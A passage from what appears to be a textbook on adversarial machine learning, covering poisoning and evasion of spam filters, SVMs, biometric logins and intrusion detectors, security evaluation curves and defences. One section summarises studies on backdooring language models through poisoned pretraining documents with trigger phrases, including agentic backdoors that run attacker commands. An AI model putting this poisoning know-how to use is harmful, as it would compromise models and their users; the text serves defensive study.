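Partial knowledge works because wrong guesses weaken the attack only slightly, so a few correct guesses outweigh many omissions. When the attacker leaves a word out, its score falls slightly, since there is now more spam without it. In the worked example, the common word's score would rise from 0.091 to 0.23 if the attack emails contained it, but would fall only to 0.089 if they did not.

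### Two defences and their gaps

Nelson and colleagues then tried to protect SpamBayes. Their first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what each email would do to the filter before allowing the filter to learn from it:

1. Draw 20 emails for training and 50 for testing at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
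3. Compare how many of the 50 test emails each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, five times in all, and average the difference.
5. Reject the new email if it makes the results much worse.

The small training sets help because one email among 21 has a much larger effect than one among 10,000. Each dictionary attack email reduced the number of correctly delivered test emails by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam.

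However, RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack harms one email that has not arrived yet, but RONI's test emails all come from mail already received. In the bilevel problem, the attacker measures success on a *D*ᵥ that contains the future bid, which the defender does not have. More test emails would help only if some of them resembled the target.

The second defence leaves the poison in the training set and moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate email, so the order of the messages may survive even though the fixed thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9 no longer suit them. The defender trains on half of her data, scores the other half and sets new thresholds from the results. For a possible threshold *t*, she calculates

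g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate email scoring above t)

and chooses the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

Under dictionary attacks, the adjusted filter never marked legitimate email as spam and marked only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it marked almost all of the spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the inbox, so the user has to sort the spam herself. Nelson and colleagues did not test this defence on focused attacks, and there is little reason to expect it to work there. A focused attack raises one email's spam score above those of similar emails, which changes the ranking of emails as well as their scores.

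### Poisoning a support vector machine

SpamBayes was easy to analyse because it scores each word separately. But in an SVM, one new training example can change the influence of many others. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate these changes without retraining the classifier for every possible attack.

With labels *y* of +1 and −1, an SVM computes the score

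f(x) = Σ αⱼ yⱼ K(xⱼ, x) + b

The sum runs over the training examples *xⱼ*, *K* measures similarity, and *b* is a constant. Training gives each example *j* an influence αⱼ between 0 and a limit *C*. Examples that the SVM classifies correctly and that lie beyond the required distance from the boundary get α = 0 and don't affect the score. Examples on the wrong side, or too close to the boundary, get α = *C*. Those exactly at the required distance are margin support vectors and usually have a value in between.

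The attacker adds one example *x_c* with a label of his choice and moves it around to find the most harmful position. After training, two conditions hold:

- yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 for every margin support vector *i*
- Σ αⱼ yⱼ = 0 over all training examples

If he moves *x_c* very slightly, its similarity to the other examples changes, and the influence values and *b* must shift to keep both conditions true. As long as no example changes group, there is one equation for each unknown, so he can solve for the shift. This tells him how the trained classifier will respond, and from that he obtains the gradient of its loss on his validation set. The attack then climbs this gradient:

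1. Copy an example of the class under attack and give it the other class's label.
2. Add it to the training data and update the SVM.
3. Calculate the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the position of the added example.
4. Move the example a small, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss hardly rises any more.

The steps have to be small because the calculation fails once an example changes group. The attack also stalls if the added example ends up with α = 0, since that example then has no influence on the classifier. Like the evasion attack on PDF detectors, it may stop at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

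The attacker also needs a limit on how far he can move the example. In a linear SVM, an added example contributes at most *C* times its own feature values to the weights, so it can have a large influence if those values are large enough. Biggio and colleagues therefore stop the attack when the example moves too far from the rest of the data.

They tested the method on linear SVMs trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as "7" and "1". In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of the increase came from altering the image, since a mislabelled but otherwise unchanged digit did considerably less harm. The attack made the copied "7" look more like a "1" by straightening its lower part. The error kept rising as they added more images one at a time, though the results varied a lot between runs.

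One image in about a hundred is again roughly 1% of the training data. But 100 images make a very small training set, and the experiment doesn't show that 1% would do the same damage to a large one. Biggio and colleagues also give their attacker the complete training data, which they call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst case. They consider the attacker's control over labels an important practical limitation. The attacker needs the learner to accept a "7" labelled as a "1", and a person labelling the images would probably reject that label for the initial image, though perhaps not for the final one. The SpamBayes attacker doesn't have this problem. He also doesn't have to convert feature values back into a real object, which is easy for pixels but can be hard for other features.

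### A share of the data or a number of samples

Both experiments, like Kearns and Li's theorem on malicious training examples, describe the attacker's budget as a percentage. A percentage seems natural if clean data dilute the poison. Whether they do depends on what the attacker wants the classifier to learn, and both cases are possible under SpamBayes' scoring rule.

For the rare word in the worked example, the attack emails' share of the training mail matters. If there is ten times as much clean mail, so that 50 of 50,000 legitimate emails contain the word, the same 101 attack emails raise its raw score only to 0.67, and the attacker needs 1,010 to reach 0.95 again. For a made-up word that no clean email contains, only the number of attack emails matters. Its raw score is 1 after the first attack email, and with *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, ten attack emails give it a smoothed score of 0.95,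 regardless of the amount of clean mail.

A backdoor trigger is much like the made-up word. Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) rather than counting words as SpamBayes does, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase.

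Across 72 trained models, 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor at every model size, while 100 never did. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. A designer who tests only at 0.1% is therefore assuming hundreds of times more poison than this attack needs.

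Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples they needed. How the training is arranged also matters. In another experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, they needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into the same training step. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened that backdoor.

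Counting documents is also an awkward way to measure an attack. In its account of the study, Anthropic points out that an attacker who is sure of getting one web page into the training data can make that page bigger. The SpamBayes attacker did the same with dictionary-sized emails. An attack model should therefore limit the size of the poisoned samples as well as their number.

The figure of 250 is also not a general constant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model to run an attacker's command on the user's computer and to keep doing so after extensive clean training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a model of four billion parameters issued the command on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as many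 poisoned documents, it did so on 20.0%. Each result comes from a single training run, and both runs used the same amount of training text, so they don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters for this behaviour. They do suggest that teaching a model a more difficult behaviour takes far more poisoned documents.

A share of the training data is the more natural budget for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law, *C*ε^*a*, where *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Clean training text does affect this kind of damage, as it affected the rare word in SpamBayes. But each comparison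 used the same total number of tokens, so doubling the share also doubled the number of poisoned tokens. The results are therefore consistent with a budget set as a share, but they don't rule out one set as a count.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a digit classifier on 500 poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch was added to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%. Without those images, the classifier could attribute the label "7" to either the patch or the digits 0 to 4, and the clean images ruled out the digits by pairing them with their correct labels.

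They propose a simple formula for the strength of such a backdoor:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n_c))

Here *nₚ* and *n_c* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, *q* is how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* are constants. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and *q* = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. But with 250 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise the strength above 0.14, so the attacker still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis, and it does not explain why large amounts of poison sometimes work without clean data.

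A designer cannot judge a suspicious batch of training data by training on it separately. In one language model experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no measurable effect alone but produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time once clean data were added. The designer has to test the batch in the mixture that the real classifier will learn from, and her attack model has to state how much clean data that mixture contains.

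## Measuring how performance falls under attack

Once the designer can work out the best attack on a single input, she still has to measure how much such attacks reduce the classifier's overall performance. For this she needs test data that resemble the data she would see during an attack. The 2014 scheme that describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability also includes a general method for producing such data.

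### Untouched and manipulated samples

An attack breaks the stationarity assumption, but rarely for all of the data. A spammer doesn't change anybody's legitimate email, and he may disguise only part of his own. Biggio and colleagues therefore describe each sample by three variables: its features *X*, its class *Y*, and a marker *A*, which is T (true) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and F (false) if he has not. The probability of any combination is

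p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

The three factors correspond to the three parts of the attack strategy:

- *p(Y)* is the share of each class in the data. An attacker changes it by sending more spam, for example, or by adding packets to the training data.
- *p(A|Y)* is the share of each class that he manipulates.
- *p(X|Y, A)* is the distribution of features among the manipulated or the untouched samples of a class. Untouched samples still follow the stationarity assumption, so the designer can use the data she has already collected. The distribution of manipulated samples depends on the attack.

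The features of a whole class then follow a mixture:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y)

Suppose 70% of the spam in the toy filter's collected data contains "free", and the spammer now misspells the word wherever it occurs in 60% of his emails. The share of spam in which the filter finds "free" falls to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The designer sets these factors separately for the training and test data. She changes only the test data for an evasion attack, only the training data for most poisoning attacks, and both for a backdoor attack.

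The classifier's designer can seldom write down a formula for the distribution *p(X|Y, A=T)*. For spam, she instead runs the simulated attack on real spam emails and treats the results as a sample from that distribution. This step works with any attack method, including greedy word changes and gradient descent.

Biggio and colleagues also describe two extensions. If several attacks happen at once, such as a fake face and a fake fingerprint, each gets its own marker. If legitimate email changes over time for reasons unrelated to an attack, the distribution of untouched samples can depend on the date.

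### From an attack scenario to a test result

A complete evaluation has four steps:

1. Define the attack scenario, including the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and strategy.
2. Translate it into the data model by choosing the three factors for the training data and for the test data.
3. Build the training and test sets.
4. Train the classifier on one, test it on the other and measure its performance in the usual way.

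For step 3, the designer first splits her collected data by cross-validation or a similar method. If the attack leaves one side of the split alone, she uses that side as it is. She builds the other side one sample at a time:

1. Draw a class *y* from *p(Y)*.
2. Draw *a*, either T or F, from *p(A|Y=y)*.
3. Draw the features *x* from *p(X|Y=y, A=a)*. Without a formula, pick a random sample from the stored set for this combination and leave it there, so that it can come up again.
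4. Add *x* with its true class *y* to the new set, and repeat until the set is large enough.

If half of all email is spam and the spammer disguises 60% of the spam, a test set of 10,000 emails will contain about 5,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 disguised spam emails and 2,000 undisguised ones. If the designer uses several splits of the data, they repeat the procedure for each split and average the results.

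If the attack turns each spam email into exactly one disguised email, the designer cannot have more distinct attack samples than spam emails, however large she makes the test set. Some poisoning attacks, such as the one on support vector machines (SVMs), choose each new sample based on the training set so far. For these attacks, she first draws all the classes and markers, then fills in the untouched samples, and finally adds the attack samples one by one.

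For their three case studies, Biggio and colleagues chose these settings:

| | Spam filter | Login by fingerprint and face | Network intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that the attack changes | Test data | Test data | Training data |
| Share of malicious samples | As collected | As collected | Raised in steps from 0 to 50% of the training data |
| Legitimate samples manipulated | None | None | None |
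| Malicious samples manipulated | All | All | All those in the training data |
| Source of the attack samples | Test spam after the best word changes | Impostors' attempts with one score replaced | Copies of the malicious test packets' features |

In each case the attacker manipulates either all or none of a class, so all the samples in a class come from the same component of the mixture. Leaving out the intermediate cases loses little for evasion. If the spammer disguises only half of his spam, a fixed filter's detection rate is the average of its rates on ordinary and disguised spam. Averaging doesn't work for poisoning, because the classifier learns from the mixture and may depend on it in a complicated way.

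### Eight spam filters that looked alike

In the first case study, a designer has to choose among eight linear spam filters. Four are SVMs, and four use logistic regression, another method of learning a weight for each word. In each group, one filter uses the 1,000 words that best separate spam from legitimate email in the training data, and the other three use the best 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000.

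The TREC 2007 collection contains 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. Biggio and colleagues took the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival. They trained each filter on the first 10,000 and tested it on the next 10,000, so no filter could learn from email that arrived after its test data.

One study of spam filters measured performance by a partial area under the ROC curve, called AUC₁₀%. It covers only the thresholds at which a filter blocks at most 10% of legitimate email, because blocking legitimate email does much more harm than delivering spam. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches no spam at any of these thresholds scores 0.

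The simulated spammer knew each filter completely and used the greedy procedure on every spam email in the test set. Biggio and colleagues repeated the test with increasingly large limits on the number of words the spammer could add or misspell, and plotted AUC₁₀% against the limit. A plot of performance against attack budget is called a security evaluation curve. Its first point, at a budget of zero, is the result of an ordinary test.

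At that point all eight filters performed very similarly, so an ordinary test gave the designer no reason to prefer any of them. Under attack, their curves fell at very different rates and reached zero after between 30 and 50 word changes. Once a filter scores zero, moving the threshold doesn't help, because even a threshold that blocks a tenth of all legitimate email would catch no spam.

Logistic regression with 20,000 words performed best at every budget, so the designer could choose it without knowing how many words a real spammer would change. Biggio and colleagues don't explain why this filter did best, but a likely reason is that a filter with more words can spread its weights more evenly, so each change helps the spammer less. However, the comparison used a single split of one email collection, so it doesn't show how much the curves would vary on other data.

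### A login system that one fake can defeat

The second case study looks at biometric systems that compare a user's fingerprint and face with stored records and combine the two similarity scores. It tests the common belief that an impostor would have to fake both traits to get in.

The scores came from a public collection by the US standards institute NIST, with 517 genuine attempts and 266,772 attempts by impostors. Biggio and colleagues trained the system on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. To simulate a fake fingerprint, they replaced the impostor's fingerprint score with a genuine user's and left the face score alone. They simulated a fake face the same way, replacing only the face score.

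They set the threshold so that the system accepted 90% of genuine attempts. The attack doesn't touch genuine attempts, so this figure stayed the same while the share of accepted impostors changed:

| Impostor's method | Share of impostors accepted |
|---|---|
| No fake | 0.1% |
| Fake face | About 10% |
| Fake fingerprint | About 70% |

This happens because the system multiplies two ratios, one for each score, that measure how much more likely the score is to come from a genuine user than from an impostor. Suppose a perfect fake fingerprint gives a ratio of 1,000, the impostor's own face gives 1/20, and the threshold is 10. The product is 50, so the system lets him in. It was trained on impostors who used their own fingers and faces, so it accepts a matching fingerprint with a poor face score, as it would for a genuine user in bad light. Fake fingerprints probably worked better than fake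 faces because fingerprint scores separated genuine users from impostors more clearly, which gave them more influence on the product.

These numbers depend on the pessimistic assumption of perfect fakes. Biggio and colleagues left more realistic models of fakes to separate studies.

The assumption is enough to refute the idea that a system with two traits is inherently safe from an attacker who fakes only one. But a silicone finger will usually score lower than a real one, so the 70% figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It is also close to the most that any perfect fake could achieve here, since the system accepts genuine users only 90% of the time.

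This case study has no security evaluation curve, because the attacker either has a perfect fake or has none. A designer could produce one by using the quality of the fake as the measure of attack strength. She would move the impostor's score a quarter of the way towards the genuine score, then half, then all the way, and record how many impostors get in each time. She could then see how good a fake has to be before it becomes dangerous, and compare that with the fakes people can make.

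### An intrusion detector with the wrong kernel

The third case study is a poisoning attack on a network intrusion detector. The detector is a one-class SVM, which learns only from traffic assumed to be normal and raises an alarm at anything too different. It represents each packet by the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values. The designer has to choose γ, a parameter of the SVM's kernel, which measures how similar two packets are. The larger γ is, the closer two packets' byte frequencies must be for the packets to count as similar.

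Biggio and colleagues trained on 20,000 normal packets that a web server received on one day, and tested on 20,000 from the next day plus 205 packets from real intrusions. They added the attacker's packets to the training set until these made up half of its 40,000 packets. The attacker's packets were harmless but had exactly the same byte frequencies as the intrusions.

Without an attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. But its performance dropped steeply as soon as the attacker added packets, and it was worse than γ = 0.01 once the attacker's packets made up only about 1% of the training data (about 200 packets, or roughly one for each intrusion packet in the test). With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%, and then fell very slowly.

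With a large γ, the SVM forms a narrow peak of "normality" around every training packet, including those the attacker added. An intrusion with the same features as an added packet falls on one of these peaks and looks normal. With a small γ, the SVM smooths over individual packets, so a few unusual ones don't raise the scores of similar packets much. Biggio and colleagues therefore recommend γ = 0.01, which slightly lowers accuracy when there is no attack, unless the designer thinks an attacker couldn't realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. Unlike in the spam case, the best choice depends on how much of the training data the attacker can supply.

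The nearly flat curve for γ = 0.01 makes the detector look safer than it is. AUC₁₀% depends only on how the detector ranks packets, so a high value means that some threshold would separate the intrusions from normal traffic, but the detector may not use that threshold. Biggio and colleagues fixed another setting at 0.01, which lets the SVM treat at most 1% of its training packets as abnormal, or 400 in a training set of 40,000. The 20,000 added packets are copies of the 205 intrusion packets, nearly 100 of each, so with its own threshold the detector could flag only a handful of the 205. To benefit from γ = 0.01 against a heavy attack, the designer would have to set the threshold herself, using traffic known to be clean.

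### Limits of the simulations

The results of Biggio and colleagues' method depend on the data, which they call an intrinsic limitation. Eight other filters, or the same eight on another company's email, might rank differently. A mathematical analysis could give more general results, but it needs a full model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which is very hard to develop for a real application.

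Biggio and colleagues also point out that a framework for all applications can offer only high-level guidance on how to simulate an attack. The designer has to add the constraints of the particular application, and the case studies show how much this leaves open. In the spam and intrusion tests, they changed the feature values directly and never produced an email or a packet. They do explain how an attacker could make the changes to the packets, by shuffling the bytes. The spam test limits only the number of changed words and ignores whether an email with 40 misspelled or added words would still work as an advertisement.

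### Reading a security evaluation curve

A small example shows why a designer needs the whole curve. Take the toy filter's four spam emails from the table of thresholds, with the threshold at 0. A second filter is the same except that "meeting" has a weight of −5 and the constant is −0.4. On that table's four legitimate emails the two filters make the same single mistake. If the spammer makes the best changes against each filter, they catch this much spam:

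| Words changed per email | Toy filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Without an attack, the second filter looks better. But it relies so heavily on "meeting" that a spammer can get any of these emails through by adding that one word. If the spammer makes three changes, the filters look equally bad. Only a test with one or two changes would lead the designer to choose the toy filter, and she can't know this until she has seen the curves.

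Studies of image classifiers usually plot accuracy, which falls as the attack budget grows, though some plot the error rate instead. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) follows the usual procedure of testing each network on clean images, then computing new attacks against it at every budget. Reusing attacks computed for a different network would only measure how well they transfer.

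There is also a shortcut. Some attacks look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, instead of the greatest damage within a fixed budget. If *d(x)* is the size of the change that such an attack finds for the input *x*, the accuracy at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of inputs with d(x) > ε) / (number of inputs)

An input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack has *d(x)* = 0. For the toy filter, the four spam emails need 3, 2, 1 and 0 changes, and these four numbers give the whole curve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that one run of the attack is enough to get the curve, whereas an attack with a fixed budget needs a separate run for every point unless the designer searches for the smallest budget that succeeds on each input.

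#### Curves that cross

Many comparisons of image classifiers still use a single budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a classifier's full behaviour, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) made the same criticism of attack success rates.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how much the choice of budget matters. They tested 30 networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, the budget determined which was more accurate under attack. It limited the ℓ2 norm of the change to each image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. At the usual budget of 0.5, one network classified about 70% of the attacked images correctly and the other about 59%, but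 the second overtook the first at some larger budget.

When they ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at different ℓ2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. A small change in accuracy can move a network several places, because many of the networks are nearly equal. On a score out of 100 that covers the whole curve, 11 of the 20 were within about six points of each other. The crossing curves are better evidence that the ranking depends on the budget, since in that pair a lead of 11 points disappeared.

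Scionis and colleagues propose to rank classifiers by the area under the curve, as a share of the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve uses, for each image, the result of the network that resisted the longest. Nobody has to pick a budget to compute this score, but it weights every budget equally, including those that no real attacker has, and two curves with equal areas can still cross. If the attack model limits a spammer to changing five words, the designer should compare the curves only up to five words.

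She also has to choose which measure of change goes on the horizontal axis. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 networks, and the one that came first when the budget limited the largest change to any pixel value came between 13th and 16th when they measured the changes in three other ways. A security evaluation curve therefore describes a classifier's performance against one kind of change, and a good result doesn't carry over to another kind.

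#### Curves that never reach zero

A simulated attack may miss a smaller change that would also have worked. The measured curve is then too high, and a better attack can only lower it. Scionis and colleagues use this to save computing time. They reject a new network without further tests if its curve after a fast attack is already below an established network's curve after a slow one. This is sensible but not quite conclusive, because a still better attack might lower the established network's curve too.

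A curve of accuracy against attack budget can show that an attack is too weak. Accuracy should never rise with the budget, since an attacker with a larger budget doesn't have to use all of it. At a large enough budget, every classifier has to fail. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker can change each by 0.5, he can turn any image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing. With no limit, he can replace the image with one from another class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends extending the curve to larger budgets until accuracy reaches zero, and treats an unlimited attack that doesn't get there as a sign of a mistake in applying it.

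*Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) draws the same conclusion and adds that an evaluation should aim to show when a defence fails rather than which attacks it withstands. For example, the neural networks that detected malicious PDF files seemed secure until Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry component to the attack.

But this check assumes that a larger budget eventually lets the attacker do anything, which isn't true of every attack model. Suppose the toy filter's spammer can add words but not misspell any. One added word gets the email with "click", "offer" and "cash" through, so the filter catches two of the four spam emails. It still catches those two however many words he adds, because "meeting", "report" and "thanks" together lower a score by only 2.4, and the two emails score 2.7 and 3.7. The curve stays at one half even though the attack is the best possible.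 When a curve levels off, the designer should check whether her attack model lets the attacker turn a malicious input into one that the classifier accepts before she concludes that the attack is weak.

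## Choosing a defence for the stated attack

If a classifier's security evaluation curve falls too early, the designer needs a defence, and the attack model can guide her choice. Some defences limit what the attacker knows, and others limit what he can change. The rest alter how the classifier learns, so that an attacker with the same knowledge and capability does less damage.

Barreno and colleagues sorted the defences known in 2010 by class of attack. They divide them mainly by influence, and treat attackers who can send test inputs separately:

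| Attack class | Limits on knowledge | Limits on capability | Changes to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory, without test inputs | Keep the training data secret; use a classifier too complex to guess | Choose features that are hard to disguise | Train a classifier that expects manipulated inputs |
| Exploratory, with test inputs | Randomise the answers; withhold or falsify feedback | None listed | None listed |
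| Causative | None listed | Remove harmful training examples | Use statistics that a few examples can't distort; combine several classifiers |

They propose no separate defences for integrity and availability attacks. They also warn that a change that helps against the worst attack will generally make the classifier less effective on average, so each defence has to help enough to justify that loss.

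### Limiting what the attacker knows

A defender can control the feedback an attacker receives more easily than the attacker's knowledge of the training data, which an outsider can partly guess. Mail systems can block remote images, which is the remedy for Graham-Cumming's second attack on POPFile, and can also suppress bounce messages. Barreno and colleagues also suggest sending false feedback so that the attacker draws the wrong conclusions from tests.

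Randomised answers make each test less informative, but they also cause errors for ordinary users. Suppose the toy filter gives the wrong answer at random for one email in ten. A spammer who sends every test email five times and takes the majority answer will be misled less than 1% of the time. He needs five times as many queries, while the filter's users lose a tenth of the legitimate email it would otherwise deliver. The designer could confine the random errors to emails near the threshold, but the spammer could still repeat his tests there. Barreno and colleagues concede that randomising hides nothing from a patient attacker and expect it to suit few applications.

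### Limiting what the attacker can change

A spammer gets past the toy filter by writing "fr3e" because the filter treats it as an unknown word. D. Sculley and others built a spam filter that matches words inexactly, so that a few added, missing or substituted characters make little difference. If the toy filter did this, misspelling would no longer work. A spammer who wanted to keep all five spam words could only add "meeting", "report" and "thanks", which would lower his score from 3.7 to 1.3, and the filter would still block the email. However, inexact matching can mistake innocent words for suspicious ones. A filter that tolerates one wrong character would match "tree" to "free" and block a gardener's email.

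Anagram, a network intrusion detector, makes intrusions harder to disguise in two ways. It looks at sequences of bytes, usually three to seven long, instead of single bytes. Shuffling an intrusion's bytes, which worked against the detector of Biggio and colleagues, changes these sequences. Anagram also tests several randomly chosen parts of each packet separately, so the attacker has to make every part look normal.

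Vetting the training data limits a causative attacker in a similar way. Barreno and colleagues tested Reject On Negative Impact, the vetting method for SpamBayes, on mail without attacks. Training took about a hundred times as long, and the share of legitimate email classified correctly fell from 97% to 95%, although the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%.

### Learning from partly poisoned data

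If some poisoned data gets past the vetting, the learning method can still limit its effect. Robust statistics, the study of methods that tolerate bad data, measures this by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker move the result as far as he likes. Suppose a detector learns the typical packet size from 100 packets, of which 99 have 500 bytes and one, sent by the attacker, has 50,500. The mean is 1,000 bytes, twice the normal size, and a larger packet would raise it further. The median is still 500, and the attacker would have to send about half of the packets to control it. However, on clean, normally distributed data, the median needs about 57% more samples than the mean to reach the same precision.

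The designer can also combine several classifiers, called experts, and give more weight to those that have done well so far. For some versions of this method, the average loss per round provably approaches that of the best single expert, whatever data the attacker supplies. This guarantee is of little use if the attack defeats every expert, but the designer can add a new one whenever an attack succeeds.

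### Spreading the weights evenly

The toy filter is easy to evade because it puts most of its weight on "prize" and "free". Suppose the designer gives each spam word a weight of 0.9 and each legitimate word a weight of −0.8, and leaves the constant at −0.8. An email with all five spam words still scores 3.7, but each misspelling now lowers the score by only 0.9. After four changes the score is 0.1, so the spammer needs five changes instead of three.

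The table compares the two filters on the four spam emails from the table of thresholds. It shows how many each filter catches when the spammer can misspell or add words, and when he can only add them:

| Words changed per email | Original weights, any change | Even weights, any change | Original weights, added words only | Even weights, added words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
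| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The even weights do at least as well as the original weights at every budget against the spammer the designer had in mind, but they do worse against a spammer who only adds words, once that spammer can add three or more. The email with "prize" and "free" scored 2.7 under the original weights, too much for added words to offset. It scores only 1.0 under even weights, which added words can offset.

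The even weights can also make the filter block more legitimate mail. Both filters make the same single mistake on the table's four legitimate emails. But another legitimate email, "Please bring cash", scores −0.6 with the old filter and 0.1 with the new one. The new filter blocks it because the even weights count "cash", previously weak evidence of spam, as strong evidence.

A learning algorithm can produce such weights itself. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) did this for Drebin, the Android malware detector, with a method called Sec-SVM. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) gives the learning problem as:

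minimise ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)), subject to a lower and an upper limit on every weight *wₖ*

This is an ordinary linear SVM with limits on its weights. The label *y* is 1 for malicious examples and −1 for legitimate ones, and *C* sets how much mistakes count. Since no feature can have a very large weight, the classifier has to rely on many features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* reports more even weights and better security than earlier, less principled methods. But *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) rebuilt both detectors and found Sec-SVM less accurate than the plain SVM. The 2019 paper attributes part of the loss to the defence and part to minor problems in its own training procedure.

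### Training against deleted features

Limits on the weights are a general precaution. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built a specific attack into the learning problem. Their attacker can delete up to *K* features from each input, setting them to 0, as a misspelling does in the toy filter. Against a linear classifier, his best choice is the *K* features that contribute most to the correct answer. If *sᵢ* is their total contribution for example *i*, the learner has to

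minimise ½ Σ wⱼ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + sᵢ)

The email with all five spam words scores 3.7 on both toy filters, so an ordinary SVM, which has no *sᵢ* in its formula, assigns it a loss of 0 in both cases. At *K* = 2, an attacker facing the original weights deletes "prize" and "free", so *sᵢ* is 3.5 and the loss including it is 1 − 3.7 + 3.5 = 0.8. With even weights, *sᵢ* is only 1.8 and the loss stays at 0. Training on this loss therefore tends to spread the weights, but only as far as two deletions require.

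Globerson and Roweis showed that this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently. But the program has a variable for every feature of every training example, so it was practical only with about a thousand examples and a thousand features.

In tests on SpamBase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, the new filter made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even when no words were deleted. Both had learned from only 50 emails, and the ordinary SVM may have overfitted them, so the result doesn't show that the defence would preserve accuracy on unaltered emails if there were more training data. On email from one researcher's mailbox, the new filter did better than the ordinary SVM with up to 20 deleted words. With more deletions, both filters were no better than putting every email in the more common class.

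A test on handwritten digits gave similar results, but it made the designer's task easier than it would be in practice. Globerson and Roweis deleted pixels at random, although they had designed the method for the worst deletions. They also chose *K* using images with the same number of deletions as the test images. A designer wouldn't have such images before the attack.

The model is too pessimistic in assuming that the attacker also deletes features from legitimate inputs. It is also too optimistic because it doesn't let him add features, so whatever the value of *K*, the model doesn't cover a spammer who adds the word "meeting".

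### Anticipating the attacker's response

Dalvi and colleagues designed a filter that works backwards from each email to what the spammer may have started with. For an email *x′*, it calculates the probability that a spammer would send exactly this email:

P_A(x′|spam) = Σ P(x|spam), over every original *x* that the spammer would turn into *x′*

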